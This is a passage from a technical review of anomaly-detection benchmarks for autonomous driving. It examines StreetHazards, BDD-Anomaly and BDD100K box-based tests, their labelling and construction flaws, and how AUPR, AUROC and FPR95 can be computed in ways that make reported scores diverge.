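For a more direct check, a researcher could use the exact labels to compare the anomaly scores of ordinary road and building pixels in the fourth, fifth and sixth towns, all of which are new to the network. Higher scores in one town would mean that the detector treats that town's scenery as more unusual, regardless of the hazards there. Distance and weather would have to be similar across the three samples, since both can change the scores.

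### Can a rendered street stand in for a real one?

Chan and colleagues object to the synthetic images in both CAOS and Fishyscapes, which they consider neither realistic nor representative of situations that can arise in the real world. These are separate complaints, because a lifelike image of a submarine on a sidewalk would still not represent anything drivers meet.

StreetHazards is clearly not representative of real roads, so a detection rate of, say, 80% on it would not mean that a car detects 80% of the strange objects on its route. That matters less when comparing detectors, because testing them on a wide assortment of objects is a reasonable way to find those that work only on a narrow range. Simulation also lets the designers control everything in the training images, so they can be certain, as Bogdoll and colleagues note, that the anomalies are absent from them. With photographs,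 someone would have to check thousands of backgrounds to be sure of this.

The lack of realism is a more serious problem, because a detector may work on rendered images and fail on photographs. There is some evidence that detectors trained on photographs can work on rendered images. *Maskomaly* (2023) introduces a detector that was not trained on StreetHazards, yet its average precision there was 3.8 points higher than that of any detector trained on the dataset without additional outside data. A carmaker, however, needs to know whether a detector that works in the simulator will also work on the road.

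In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) give the best reply to Chan and colleagues on this point, though with a different kind of synthetic image. They used an image generator to add 42 kinds of unfamiliar object, including bathtubs and kangaroos as in StreetHazards, to real photographs from Cityscapes. They then compared how 40 segmentation networks scored on these images and on real photographs of anomalies. The correlation between synthetic and real scores was about 0.8 for 656 generated images that people had selected for realism, and somewhat weaker for all 23,040.

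They also painted ordinary cars into the photographs as a control. The networks responded to these much as they did to real cars, and quite differently than to the unfamiliar objects, so traces of the image generator do not explain the results.

A correlation of 0.8 means the synthetic scores account for about 64% of the variation in the real ones. That is enough to weed out weak networks, but not to decide between two strong ones. The 40 networks ranged from small, fast models to large modern ones, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores match, because every network could score ten points lower on real anomalies without changing it.

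The result applies only partly to StreetHazards. Loiseau and colleagues changed a small area of real street scenes, while StreetHazards scenes are entirely rendered. They also concluded that testing works best with the most realistic images, and the odd sizes and positions of objects in StreetHazards make it less realistic. Testing how well the result applies would require running a similar set of detectors on StreetHazards and on real anomalies, then comparing the rankings.

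Simulated weather should be checked separately against real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares digitally altered photographs with real bad conditions. Performance on the two agreed well on average, but the agreement was closer for snow than for fog and brightness, where it was weak. The altered photographs weren't simulator scenes, but the results show that artificial weather can be a good substitute for some conditions and a poor one for others.

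Researchers have recently responded to the faults of StreetHazards by using better synthetic scenes. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) rejected StreetHazards because its anomalies are unrealistic and appear in irrelevant parts of the scene. They chose another CARLA dataset that puts hazards at critical points on the road. *ClimaOoD* (2025) places objects in its synthetic images according to the shape of the road and the depth of the scene, so that hazards have a believable size and stand on the ground.

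## What does BDD100K contain, and how are unfamiliar objects defined in it?

BDD100K (short for Berkeley DeepDrive) contains 100,000 short driving videos from the United States, making it by far the largest of the three datasets. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built it for ordinary driving tasks and did not choose objects for being unusual, so researchers have to define what counts as unfamiliar. BDD-Anomaly does this by holding out rare classes. A separate test for object detectors treats BDD100K's classes as known and takes unfamiliar objects from other photo collections.

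### A hundred thousand drives

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built *BDD100K* to cover more places and conditions than earlier driving datasets. They obtained videos from tens of thousands of drivers through the dashcam company Nexar. Each video lasts 40 seconds, and the whole collection runs to about 1,100 hours, compared with ten labelled minutes in CamVid. The videos come from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous regions. They show city streets, residential areas and highways in clear weather, rain and snow, and about as many were filmed at night as during the day.

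BDD100K supports ten tasks. Some, such as tagging the weather, finding lane markings and marking where the car may drive, use single images. Others involve following objects through a video or predicting what the driver will do. None of them tests whether a system notices objects outside its class list.

Two sets of BDD100K labels matter for tests of unfamiliar objects, boxes around objects and labels for every pixel. Annotators drew the boxes in the frame at the tenth second of each of the 100,000 videos. The boxes cover ten classes: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Labelling every pixel takes much longer, so only 10,000 images have pixel labels. Of these, 7,000 are for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The pixel labels distinguish 40 classes, but Yu and colleagues report segmentation results for 19 of them.

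It is not entirely clear how the two sets relate. Yu and colleagues write that they sampled the 10,000 videos at random from the whole dataset. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) describes the 10,000 images as a separate package that overlaps heavily with the 100,000 frames but is not a subset of them. Anyone who trains on the 100,000 frames and tests on the pixel-labelled images should check for shared scenes, because some of the test streets may also appear in the training data.

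### A detector trained only on daylight

Yu and colleagues used the variety of their videos to test how well an object detector works in unfamiliar conditions. They trained three copies of Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws a box around each object and names its class. They trained the first on 30,000 daytime images, the second on 30,000 images from other times of day and the third on a random mix. The table shows their average precision (AP). For boxes, AP rises when a detector finds more of the objects, places its boxes more accurately and draws fewer false ones.

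| Training images | AP by day | AP at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images scored seven points lower on images taken at other times. Unfamiliarity explains only part of this drop, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a gap between the two conditions that future work needs to bridge. The detector trained on the dark images scored 25.3 on them, only 1.7 points more than the daytime detector. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the images themselves, which are harder for any detector because objects are less visible at night. Unfamiliar light had a larger effect on the daytime images, where the detector trained on images from other times scored 4.7 points less than the daytime one.

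A similar comparison between city and other scenes gave an odder result. A detector trained in cities scored higher on scenes outside cities (26.5) than one trained outside them (24.3). City images may contain more objects to learn from.

All these scores measure how well a detector finds cars, pedestrians and other known objects in unfamiliar light or surroundings. They do not show whether the detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy, as a warning system would need. BDD-Anomaly does not test this either, because day, night, rain and snow appear throughout BDD100K and a network trained on it has already seen those conditions. This makes it easier to measure responses to unfamiliar objects alone. To test unfamiliar objects and conditions together, a researcher could use the tags for weather, scene and time of day to train on daytime images and test on motorcycles at night.

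### Moving the motorcycles out of training

Hendrycks and colleagues made BDD-Anomaly from the 8,000 images in the pixel-labelled training and validation sets. They moved every image containing any of a few rare classes to a new test set and kept the rest for training and validation.

Whole images containing motorcycles were removed from the training set. Keeping them and marking the motorcycle pixels as void would have been simpler, and the network would still have learned no label for motorcycles. But it would have processed hundreds of them during training, and their shapes could have influenced what it learned about the pixels around them. Removing the images also discards every car, building and tree in them, which matters little when 6,000 other images remain. Such losses would matter more in CamVid, which has only 367 training images.

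Unlike pasted and rendered objects, the unfamiliar objects in BDD100K have no seams or mismatched light, and they appear where such objects are normally found. About half the dataset's boxed objects are partly hidden, and a bicycle behind a parked car is a more realistic challenge than a fully visible object in an implausible place. Chan and colleagues count 810 different scenes in the 810 test images of the larger version, so the images are much closer to independent than those in StreetHazards, which come in sequences.

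BDD-Anomaly contains only single frames, but the objects in them also appear in the surrounding video. If a researcher can match an image to its video, a detector that relies on movement could use the neighbouring frames, which is impossible with CamVid OOD.

Hendrycks and colleagues were not allowed to redistribute BDD100K's images, so they published only the label files. Users download the 10,000 images from the BDD website and match them to the labels by identification number.

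### Two versions under one name

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) held out two classes, motorcycle and train, in the first version of BDD-Anomaly, described in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*. When they revised the paper as *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, they added bicycle but kept the dataset's name.

| Held-out classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
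|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle, train | 6,688 | 951 | 361 |
| motorcycle, train, bicycle | 6,280 | 910 | 810 |

Both rows add up to 8,000. The change moved 449 images into the test set, and these must be the images with a bicycle but no motorcycle or train. More than half of the three-class test set therefore consists of images that the two-class version uses for training or validation.

Papers have used both versions of BDD-Anomaly. Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet on the two-class version. Basart's thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses the three-class version, as does *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022). *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports results on both and marks the two-class version with an asterisk. It credits that version to Besnier and colleagues,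 though Hendrycks and colleagues had published it two years before them. If a results table gives only the name "BDD-Anomaly", readers can usually identify the version by the number of test images.

Scores on the two versions are not comparable, mainly because flagging a bicycle counts as a false alarm in the two-class version and as a correct detection in the three-class version. The networks are also trained on different images, and having a bicycle class affects how a network classifies motorcycles. A network with that class may label a motorcycle as a bicycle with high confidence, since both have two wheels, handlebars and often a rider. A network without it is more likely to spread its confidence over several classes that match poorly.

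In Hendrycks and colleagues' own results, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 84.2% to 87.7% when bicycles were added to the anomalies, but its average precision fell from 6.3% to 3.7%. The same method therefore looks better or worse on the new version depending on the measure. A paper that compares its three-class score with an older two-class score could misjudge whether its method is an improvement.

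BDD-Anomaly can also penalise a detector for correctly flagging riders as unfamiliar. The standard list of 19 classes has a separate class for a person on a bicycle or motorcycle. Removing every image with either vehicle from the training set must leave hardly any riders in it, yet rider is not one of the held-out classes, so the test counts a flagged rider's pixels as false alarms. How much this matters depends on which labels a paper uses. Hendrycks and colleagues mention 18 original classes where Yu and colleagues list 19, and if the missing class is rider, the problem may not arise with the 18-class labels. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* avoids the problem by holding out rider together with train, motorcycle and bicycle, but this creates another split of the same images, and scores on it are not comparable with those on either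 version of BDD-Anomaly.

### How many anomalies are there?

Hendrycks and colleagues state that BDD100K contains 180 trains, 4,296 motorcycles and 10,229 bicycles. These figures, which total 14,705 objects, are too high for BDD-Anomaly. Chan and colleagues counted 1,231 separate patches of anomaly pixels in the 810 test images. A pole in front of a bicycle can split it into two patches, and a row of parked bicycles can form one, but such effects cannot account for a twelvefold difference.

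The figures almost certainly come from the box labels. *SalienDet* (2023), a paper on detecting unknown objects, counts 179 trains among BDD100K's boxes and excludes them from its experiments because there are so few. For the pixel-labelled images, Yu and colleagues report only a few hundred motorcycles and a few dozen trains, but nearly 60,000 cars.

If the mix of classes is similar in both sets of labels, about 70% of the anomalous objects in the three-class version are bicycles and about 1% are trains. A high score then mostly means that a detector finds bicycles. Trains count for more if scores are calculated per pixel, because one train can cover as much of an image as dozens of bicycles. The anomalous patches vary greatly in size, covering 0.55% of the image on average with a standard deviation of 1.84 percentage points. All the anomalies together cover 0.83% of the pixels.

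Because there are so few trains, any claim about them is unreliable, but their rarity also makes them a natural class to hold out of training. Yu and colleagues trained a segmentation network on all 19 classes, including trains. Its intersection over union for trains was zero, meaning it labelled no train pixel correctly in the test, compared with 35.5% for motorcycles and 49.9% for bicycles. The network learned almost nothing about trains even when they were on the training list, so removing them makes little difference to what it learns.

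The selection of images may also have changed the scenery. Bicycles are more common in city streets than on highways, so moving every image with a bicycle probably made the test set more urban than the training set. A detector that scores dense streets as slightly unusual would then raise more false alarms in the test. Comparing BDD100K's scene tags between the two sets would show how large the shift is, for the images that have tags.

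### Wrong labels, and objects that networks already know

Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on BDD-Anomaly when they built *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, their own benchmark for unfamiliar objects on roads, partly because they had found labelling mistakes in it. In their examples, annotators labelled ordinary parts of a street as a train or a bicycle, so the test treats familiar things as anomalies.

A few such mistakes among 8,000 images would hardly matter in ordinary segmentation, but they can do more harm here because so few pixels are anomalous. If a stretch of wall covering 10% of an image is labelled train, it has as many pixels as 18 anomaly patches of average size. A good detector correctly gives the wall a low anomaly score, and is penalised as much as if it had missed all 18 patches. The harm is greatest for a measure that sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomaly pixels. If more than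 5% of the pixels labelled anomalous really belong to walls and roads, the threshold must drop until the detector flags ordinary surfaces everywhere.

Chan and colleagues don't count the mistakes, so their examples don't show how much the mistakes distort the scores. The test set has at most 810 images, so a person who spent two minutes on each could check them all in under four working days. The reverse mistake is harder to rule out. If annotators overlooked a motorcycle, or labelled it as a bicycle in the two-class version, it would have stayed in the training set, and finding it would mean searching more than 6,000 images.

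The other reason for rejecting the dataset is that motorcycles, bicycles and trains are all classes in Cityscapes, the usual training set for segmentation networks at the time. A network trained on Cityscapes has therefore learned to label the objects that BDD-Anomaly treats as anomalies. A detector built on that network should give these objects low anomaly scores, which the test would count as errors.

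This is a sound reason not to test a Cityscapes network on BDD-Anomaly. It matters less for the use Hendrycks and colleagues intended, because their dataset includes its own training images, with the held-out classes removed. Galesso and colleagues followed this procedure. They trained one set of networks on these images for the BDD-Anomaly test, and used networks trained on Cityscapes or the full BDD100K only for other benchmarks. The street images used to train the BDD-Anomaly networks contained no motorcycles, and the networks had no label for them.

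Training on American street images also makes the test scores more meaningful. When Yu and colleagues tested a network trained on Cityscapes on images of American streets, it labelled some of the sky as building and failed to recognise American traffic signs. A detector built on that network would probably have flagged many of these areas as unfamiliar, so its score on motorcycles would have been a poor measure of how well it picked out motorcycles.

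The three classes may still be familiar to the network, even if they are new to the segmentation training. Most networks start from weights learned on general photographs, which may well include bicycles and trains. Hendrycks and colleagues' network started from weights learned on ImageNet.

Held-out classes are also only what Bogdoll and colleagues call hypothetical anomalies. Measuring how well a system without a motorcycle class detects motorcycles has no practical use in itself. The test is useful only if success with a held-out motorcycle predicts success with something truly rare, such as a fallen piano. BDD-Anomaly provides little basis for such a prediction because it holds out only two or three classes, all of them vehicles and two of them with wheels and handlebars. Hendrycks and colleagues meant researchers to use it together with StreetHazards, which has a far wider range of unfamiliar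 objects.

The choice of classes matters as well as their number. Bogdoll and colleagues describe Vistas-NP, a larger dataset from 2020 with more than 11,000 test images. Its creators avoided the classes held out in BDD-Anomaly because they were concerned that a train looks much like a bus, which remains a known class. They instead held out every class of human being, since nothing else on a street looks very much like a person. This makes the unfamiliar objects more distinct, but it also makes the test less demanding, because an unknown object on a real road may well resemble a known one.

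### Boxes from one dataset, strangers from another

BDD100K has ten times as many images with boxes as with pixel labels, and a separate line of research uses these boxes. The standard test in this research comes from *VOS* (short for virtual outlier synthesis), by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022). *VOS* opens with an example in which a detector trained on BDD100K gave a moose one of its ten labels with high confidence.

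Researchers first train an object detector on BDD100K's ten classes. They then run it on BDD100K's validation images and on images from COCO or OpenImages, two collections of everyday photographs, after removing any COCO or OpenImages pictures that contain one of the ten classes. A scoring method scores each box the detector draws by how familiar its contents seem. Every box in a BDD100K image counts as known, and every box in the other images counts as unfamiliar, because the detector can only have given it a wrong label.

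The main measure, FPR95, shares its name with a segmentation measure but works the other way round. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the known boxes pass as known, then report the share of unfamiliar boxes that also pass. A lower share is better. AUROC again compares random pairs, each made up of one known box and one unfamiliar box.

Du and colleagues' method generates artificial examples of unfamiliar objects during training. Each example is a set of features, the list of numbers that represents an object in the detector just before it assigns a label. For each class, the method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of real objects, using their average and spread. It then draws random points from the distribution and keeps only very unlikely ones, which lie at the edge of the class. The detector learns to distinguish these virtual outliers from real objects, so the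 boundary of a class such as "car" ends up closer to the cars in the training data. Generating features is much easier than generating whole images, and the method needs no photographs of unfamiliar objects.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compared many methods on this test using the same type of detector. The table gives five of the results, in per cent.

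| Method | FPR95, COCO | AUROC, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.8 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| Energy score | 60.0 | 77.5 | 56.0 | 79.2 |
| Virtual outliers | 45.9 | 86.5 | 37.0 | 88.7 |
| SAFE | 23.9 | 92.0 | 14.0 | 95.3 |
| PLUM | 24.4 | 95.1 | 13.9 | 97.5 |

The energy score combines all of a box's logits into one number. Unlike softmax, it changes when every logit falls by the same amount. SAFE leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small extra network on the detector's internal signals. PLUM, Lee and colleagues' own method, needs no training. It takes features from the part of the detector before the layers that serve only the ten known classes, because those layers are not trained to preserve what makes an unknown object different.

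PLUM also compares each box only with known boxes of similar size, and treats boxes cut off by the edge of the image separately. With a single threshold for all boxes, the same distance measure wrongly rejected between 0% and 36.6% of known objects, depending on the group. With separate comparisons, the range narrowed to between 2.6% and 5.8%. Small boxes often contain distant objects, so a detector with one threshold could raise most of its false alarms about traffic far ahead while accepting almost anything nearby.

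The share of unfamiliar COCO boxes that pass as known has fallen by almost half since Du and colleagues' 2022 method. But the threshold is still set to reject 5% of known boxes. Lee and colleagues' detector drew 206,339 boxes on BDD100K's 10,000 validation images, so rejecting 5% of them means about one false alarm per image.

### Photographs that look different all over

The known boxes in this test come from BDD100K, whose images show American roads through a windscreen. The unfamiliar ones come from COCO and OpenImages, which contain pictures of animals, meals and rooms by many photographers. A method could therefore separate the two by photographic style or the presence of a road, without using any information about the object itself. Detectors that find pasted animals because they look as if they came from another camera use a similar shortcut.

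Lee and colleagues checked whether differences in image style between the collections could explain PLUM's result. For each real box, they placed a box of the same size, containing no detected object, elsewhere in the same image and tested whether PLUM could still tell the collections apart. A method that responds only to objects should score an AUROC of 50% on these empty boxes. With BDD100K as the known data, PLUM stayed within six points of that, so image style explains little of its result. Style could still explain the results of the other methods in the table. Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the advantage of virtual outliers largely disappeared once the known and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO.

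The protocol also assumes that the unfamiliar images contain no known objects. Du and colleagues write that they checked this by hand, but Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, re-examined the images and found people and parts of people, some of them labelled as such. If a detector boxes one of these people and correctly calls them a pedestrian, the test counts this as a failure to recognise an unfamiliar object. According to Lee and colleagues, He, Wu and colleagues also count known objects in these test sets in a 2025 paper on hallucinations in YOLO, a family of fast object detectors.

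Montoya and colleagues removed the images with known objects, which left 1,873 from COCO and 1,695 from OpenImages for use with BDD100K. The contamination in the COCO set was probably small. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and Bhowmik, 2024) gives the size of the COCO set for BDD100K as 1,880 images. If that is the set Du and colleagues published, the cleaning removed only seven. Seven crowded photographs could still produce dozens of pedestrian boxes, but Lee and colleagues' detector drew 2,382 boxes on the COCO images, so 70 wrong ones would be about 3% of the total. That could change which of SAFE and PLUM scores better on COCO, where their FPR95 differs by half a point, but it could not explain the gap between either of them and softmax confidence.

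### Objects that never get a box

A much larger problem is that the test ignores every object the detector fails to box. An object detector is trained to box its known classes and treat everything else as background. If an image contains a camel, the detector may box it and label it a pedestrian, or it may draw no box, which leaves the test nothing to score.

Montoya and colleagues found that a standard detector trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 45% of the COCO images and 59% of the OpenImages ones. Its published scores on OpenImages are therefore based on about two fifths of the images. Some of the boxes it did draw contain no unfamiliar object, just a patch of background that looks like a car.

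Montoya and colleagues compared the boxes with the labelled positions of the unfamiliar objects to measure what the usual scores leave out. Averaged over several types of detector, methods that rely on the detector's final outputs identified about 3% of the unfamiliar objects in the cleaned test for BDD100K, and methods that use its internal features identified about 9%. Both kinds of method therefore missed more than nine in ten unfamiliar objects on average, even though the best methods reach an AUROC well above 90% on the same test.

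These percentages depend on how confident a detector must be before it draws a box. With a lower threshold, it would catch more unfamiliar objects but also draw more false boxes. The percentages also depend on complete labels, because a detector gets no credit for correctly flagging a strange object that COCO's annotators never labelled. Correcting for either problem seems unlikely to turn 9% into a figure that a carmaker could accept.

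Objects that resembled known ones were easier to find. Montoya and colleagues also tested detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes that include dogs, cats and horses. Those detectors correctly identified about 14% of unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class, such as foxes and zebras, but they were also more likely to accept such objects as known. The objects least like any known class were the most likely to be missed, which is a problem for a car that needs to brake for whatever is in front of it.

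Segmentation avoids this gap because every motorcycle pixel in BDD-Anomaly receives an anomaly score. If a method gives one of these pixels a low score, the evaluation counts it as a miss.

*SalienDet* also uses boxes, but its unfamiliar objects come from real streets. It trains a detector to recognise pedestrians and buses in nuScenes, another driving dataset, then tests whether the detector can find trucks, bicycles, cars and motorcycles in BDD100K as unknown objects. Known and unknown objects appear in the same test images, so the detector cannot use photographic style to tell them apart. However, the training separates known from unknown objects less cleanly than BDD-Anomaly's does. Street scenes without cars are rare, and if the nuScenes images still contained cars after their labels were removed, the detector could have learned from thousands of examples to treat cars as background.

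## How is a detector scored, and why do papers report such different numbers?

One of the simplest detectors uses the segmentation network's own softmax output, giving a pixel a higher anomaly score when its largest class probability is lower. Most papers on anomaly segmentation report AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), FPR95 and AUROC. On StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUPR of 6.6% for this detector, while Besnier and colleagues report 94.7%. The two groups used different segmentation networks, but most of the gap arises because they counted different pixels as correct detections.

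### Precision, recall and three summary scores

A threshold turns anomaly scores into flags, and comparing the flags with the labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are anomaly pixels that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are anomaly pixels that it misses. False positives (FP) are ordinary pixels that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are ordinary pixels that it leaves alone. Three ratios follow from these counts:

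recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Recall is the share of anomaly pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalies. At a lower threshold, the detector flags more pixels, which raises recall and the false positive rate but usually lowers precision.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, two of which are anomalies. The table ranks all ten by anomaly score and gives the three ratios with the threshold set just below each pixel's score.

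| Rank | Anomaly score | Label | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | ordinary | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.8 | anomaly | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.7 | ordinary | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.6 | anomaly | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 to 10 | 0.5 or less | ordinary | 100% | 40% falling to 20% | 37.5% rising to 100% |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the highest threshold that still gives a recall of at least 95%. Here the detector has to catch both anomaly pixels to reach 95% recall, so FPR95 is 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the required recall to a safety threshold. However, finding the right detector threshold requires labelled anomalies, which a car on the road does not have.

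AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an anomaly pixel and an ordinary pixel, and the anomaly pixel scores higher in 13 of them, so AUROC is 81%.

AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. With R for recall and P for precision at each rank n, the usual formula is:

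AUPR = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Only ranks where recall rises add to the sum. In the example, recall rises by 50 percentage points at rank 2 and again at rank 4, and precision is 50% both times, so AUPR is 50%. Many papers call this sum average precision, or AP. Some programs instead join the points of the curve with straight lines, which would give 33% here. The two methods nearly agree when there are hundreds of thousands of pixels, unless many pixels share exactly the same score.

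### One BDD-Anomaly image in full

In the three-class version of BDD-Anomaly, Chan and colleagues found that anomalies cover 0.83% of the pixels and ordinary objects cover 81.28%, with the rest void. Hendrycks and colleagues tested six detectors on this dataset. The best one, which uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability, had an FPR95 of 14.0%. For an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels with the average mix, these figures give the following counts.

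| | Pixels in the image | Pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 7,649 | 7,267 |
| Ordinary | 749,076 | 104,871 |
| Void | 164,875 | not scored |

Precision is 7,267 / (7,267 + 104,871), or about 6.5%. The detector flags about 14 ordinary pixels for every anomaly pixel it catches. These false alarms would fill a square 324 pixels on a side. FPR95 would have to fall below 1% for half of the flagged pixels to be anomalies.

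The scores also depend on whether a paper leaves out the void pixels. If a paper counted them as ordinary and the detector flagged half of them at the same threshold, there would be about 82,000 more false alarms. FPR95 would rise to 20.5% and precision would fall to 3.7%, although the detector had not changed.

The calculation describes an average image, but the size of the anomalies varies widely between images. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the detectors based on softmax and on the largest logit both gave high anomaly scores to the borders between ordinary objects, so many of the false alarms probably form thin outlines rather than being spread evenly across the image.

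### Why AUROC can be high while AUPR is low

The detector with an FPR95 of 14.0% has an AUROC of 92.6% and an AUPR of only 5.4%. The difference comes from how rare anomalies are. If π is the anomalies' share of the scored pixels, then:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

In BDD-Anomaly, π is about 1%, which gives the precision of 6.5% calculated above. If half the pixels were anomalies, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 87%. AUROC would stay the same, because it depends only on recall and the false positive rate, neither of which changes with the number of anomalies.

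The formula also gives the score for guessing. If a detector flags pixels at random, it flags about the same share of anomalous and ordinary pixels at every threshold, so its precision is always about π. On BDD-Anomaly, this gives an AUPR of about 1%, while the AUROC is 50%. An AUPR of 5.4% is about five times the score from guessing, but false alarms still greatly outnumber correct detections.

Comparing AUPR between datasets can be misleading, as the results for softmax confidence in Yan and Elger's paper show. The method has an AUROC of 87.0% and an AUPR of 6.0% on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. On RoadAnomaly, which contains larger obstacles, its AUROC falls to 73.8% but its AUPR rises to 20.6%. Anomalies make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels in Lost and Found and, by Chan and colleagues' counts, about 14% in an enlarged version of RoadAnomaly. Measured by AUPR, the detector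 is therefore about 20 times better than guessing on Lost and Found and barely better than guessing on RoadAnomaly, even though its AUPR is higher on RoadAnomaly.

Chan and colleagues chose AUPR as their main pixel measure because it emphasises the rare class. This is reasonable for comparing detectors on a single dataset, since a driver or planning program has to deal with false alarms that have little effect on AUROC.

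### How the same method scored 6.6% and 94.7%

Besnier and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.8% for softmax confidence on StreetHazards, alongside the AUPR of 94.7%. These two figures cannot both be right if the positives are rare anomaly pixels. An AUROC of 80.8% means that an ordinary pixel outranks an anomaly pixel in about a fifth of all pairs. Given that, AUPR is highest when 80.8% of the anomaly pixels rank above every ordinary pixel and the rest rank below all of them. Precision is then 100% until recall reaches 80.8% and drops almost to zero after that, so the AUPR is at most about 81%.

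The figures make sense if the positives are the ordinary pixels, which are the majority and which the detector should score as safe. In the ten-pixel example, this makes the eight ordinary pixels the positives and ranks pixels from lowest anomaly score to highest. The first six are then all positives, and the other two positives are at ranks 8 and 10, where precision is 7/8 and 8/10. AUPR rises from 50% to 96%, while AUROC stays at 81%. FPR95 rises from 25% to 100%, because the threshold now has to accept all eight ordinary pixels, and it accepts both anomalies with them.

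On CamVid OOD, detectors are scored on how well they separate correctly labelled pixels from both the anomalies and the segmentation network's ordinary mistakes. The same seems to hold for the other two datasets. A weak detector can help check this, because an uninformative detector's AUPR is close to the share of positives. Besnier and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce the image, in which badly reproduced pixels are flagged as suspicious. The table compares its scores with the share of pixels that the segmentation network labelled correctly.

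| Dataset | Pixels labelled correctly | Autoencoder's AUROC | Autoencoder's AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | 81.8% | 59.3% | 87.1% |
| StreetHazards | 87.9% | 67.3% | 92.7% |
| BDD-Anomaly, two classes | 87.0% | 53.1% | 88.0% |

On BDD-Anomaly, the autoencoder does little better than guessing. Its AUPR is 88.0%, only one point above the share of correctly labelled pixels. If the negatives were only anomalies and covered about 1% of the pixels, even a detector that ranked every anomaly as the safest part of the image would have an AUPR of about 95%. The positives are therefore almost certainly the correctly labelled pixels, and the negatives include ordinary mistakes as well as anomalies.

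This also fits ObsNet's purpose, which is to predict wrong labels. Besnier and colleagues say their measures suit both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples. To reproduce the numbers, it helps to check which class is treated as positive in `metrics.py`, the scoring file in their public code.

It is less clear which cases their FPR95 counts as positives. They describe its aim as a low false positive rate for a guaranteed number of detected errors, which would make the errors the positives, but their AUPR figures imply the reverse. Either way, their FPR95 of 65.5% for softmax confidence on StreetHazards measures something different from the 33.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

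The network mislabelled 13% of the pixels in BDD-Anomaly. If anomalies cover about 1% of the two-class version, as they do in the three-class one, they make up only about one in 13 of the pixels a detector has to find. As on CamVid OOD, the scores therefore depend mostly on how well the detector finds ordinary mistakes.

Counting the majority as positives also makes detectors look more alike. On StreetHazards, ObsNet has an AUPR of 98.9%, only about four points higher than softmax confidence. On Chan and colleagues' benchmark, which counts anomaly pixels as positives, Besnier and colleagues list 75.4% for ObsNet and 28.0% for softmax confidence. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the images and networks differ, but a reader who saw only the StreetHazards figures would have little idea how much the methods can differ.

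Either choice of positive class is acceptable, as long as the paper names it. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* states that anomaly pixels are the positives in its StreetHazards results. The low AUPRs in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper imply that it makes the same choice. pytorch-ood, a software library for this kind of test, avoids the ambiguity by reporting both values. Its *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* calls them AUPR-OUT, with the unfamiliar examples as positives, and AUPR-IN, with the familiar ones as positives.

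### One image at a time, or all pixels together

The 1,500 test images in StreetHazards contain about 1.4 billion pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues could not fit a score for every pixel in memory, so they calculated each measure separately for each image and averaged the results. Other researchers pool the pixels of all images and calculate each measure once. The public code for Yan and Elger's detector (*RAAS*, by chrisyan) offers both options and pools by default.

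Averaging AUROC across images can hide the fact that a detector needs a different threshold for each one. Suppose that in a daytime image the ordinary pixels score between 0.1 and 0.3 and the anomaly scores 0.4. In a night image of the same size, everything looks less familiar, so the ordinary pixels score between 0.5 and 0.7 and an equally large anomaly scores 0.8. AUROC is 100% for each image, so the average is also 100%. When the pixels from both images are pooled, AUROC drops to 75%, because the daytime anomaly scores below every ordinary pixel in the night image. The pooled result is more relevant to a car that uses one fixed threshold, because any threshold low enough to detect the daytime anomaly would also flag the whole night image.

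Pooling is also biased, because large objects count for more. Suppose one image contains a train of 200,000 pixels and 19 others each contain a bicycle of 500 pixels. The bicycles add up to 9,500 pixels, or 4.5% of the anomaly pixels. A detector that finds the whole train and misses every bicycle has a recall of 95.5%, which meets the target for FPR95. If scores were averaged across images instead, the 19 images with missed bicycles would dominate the result.

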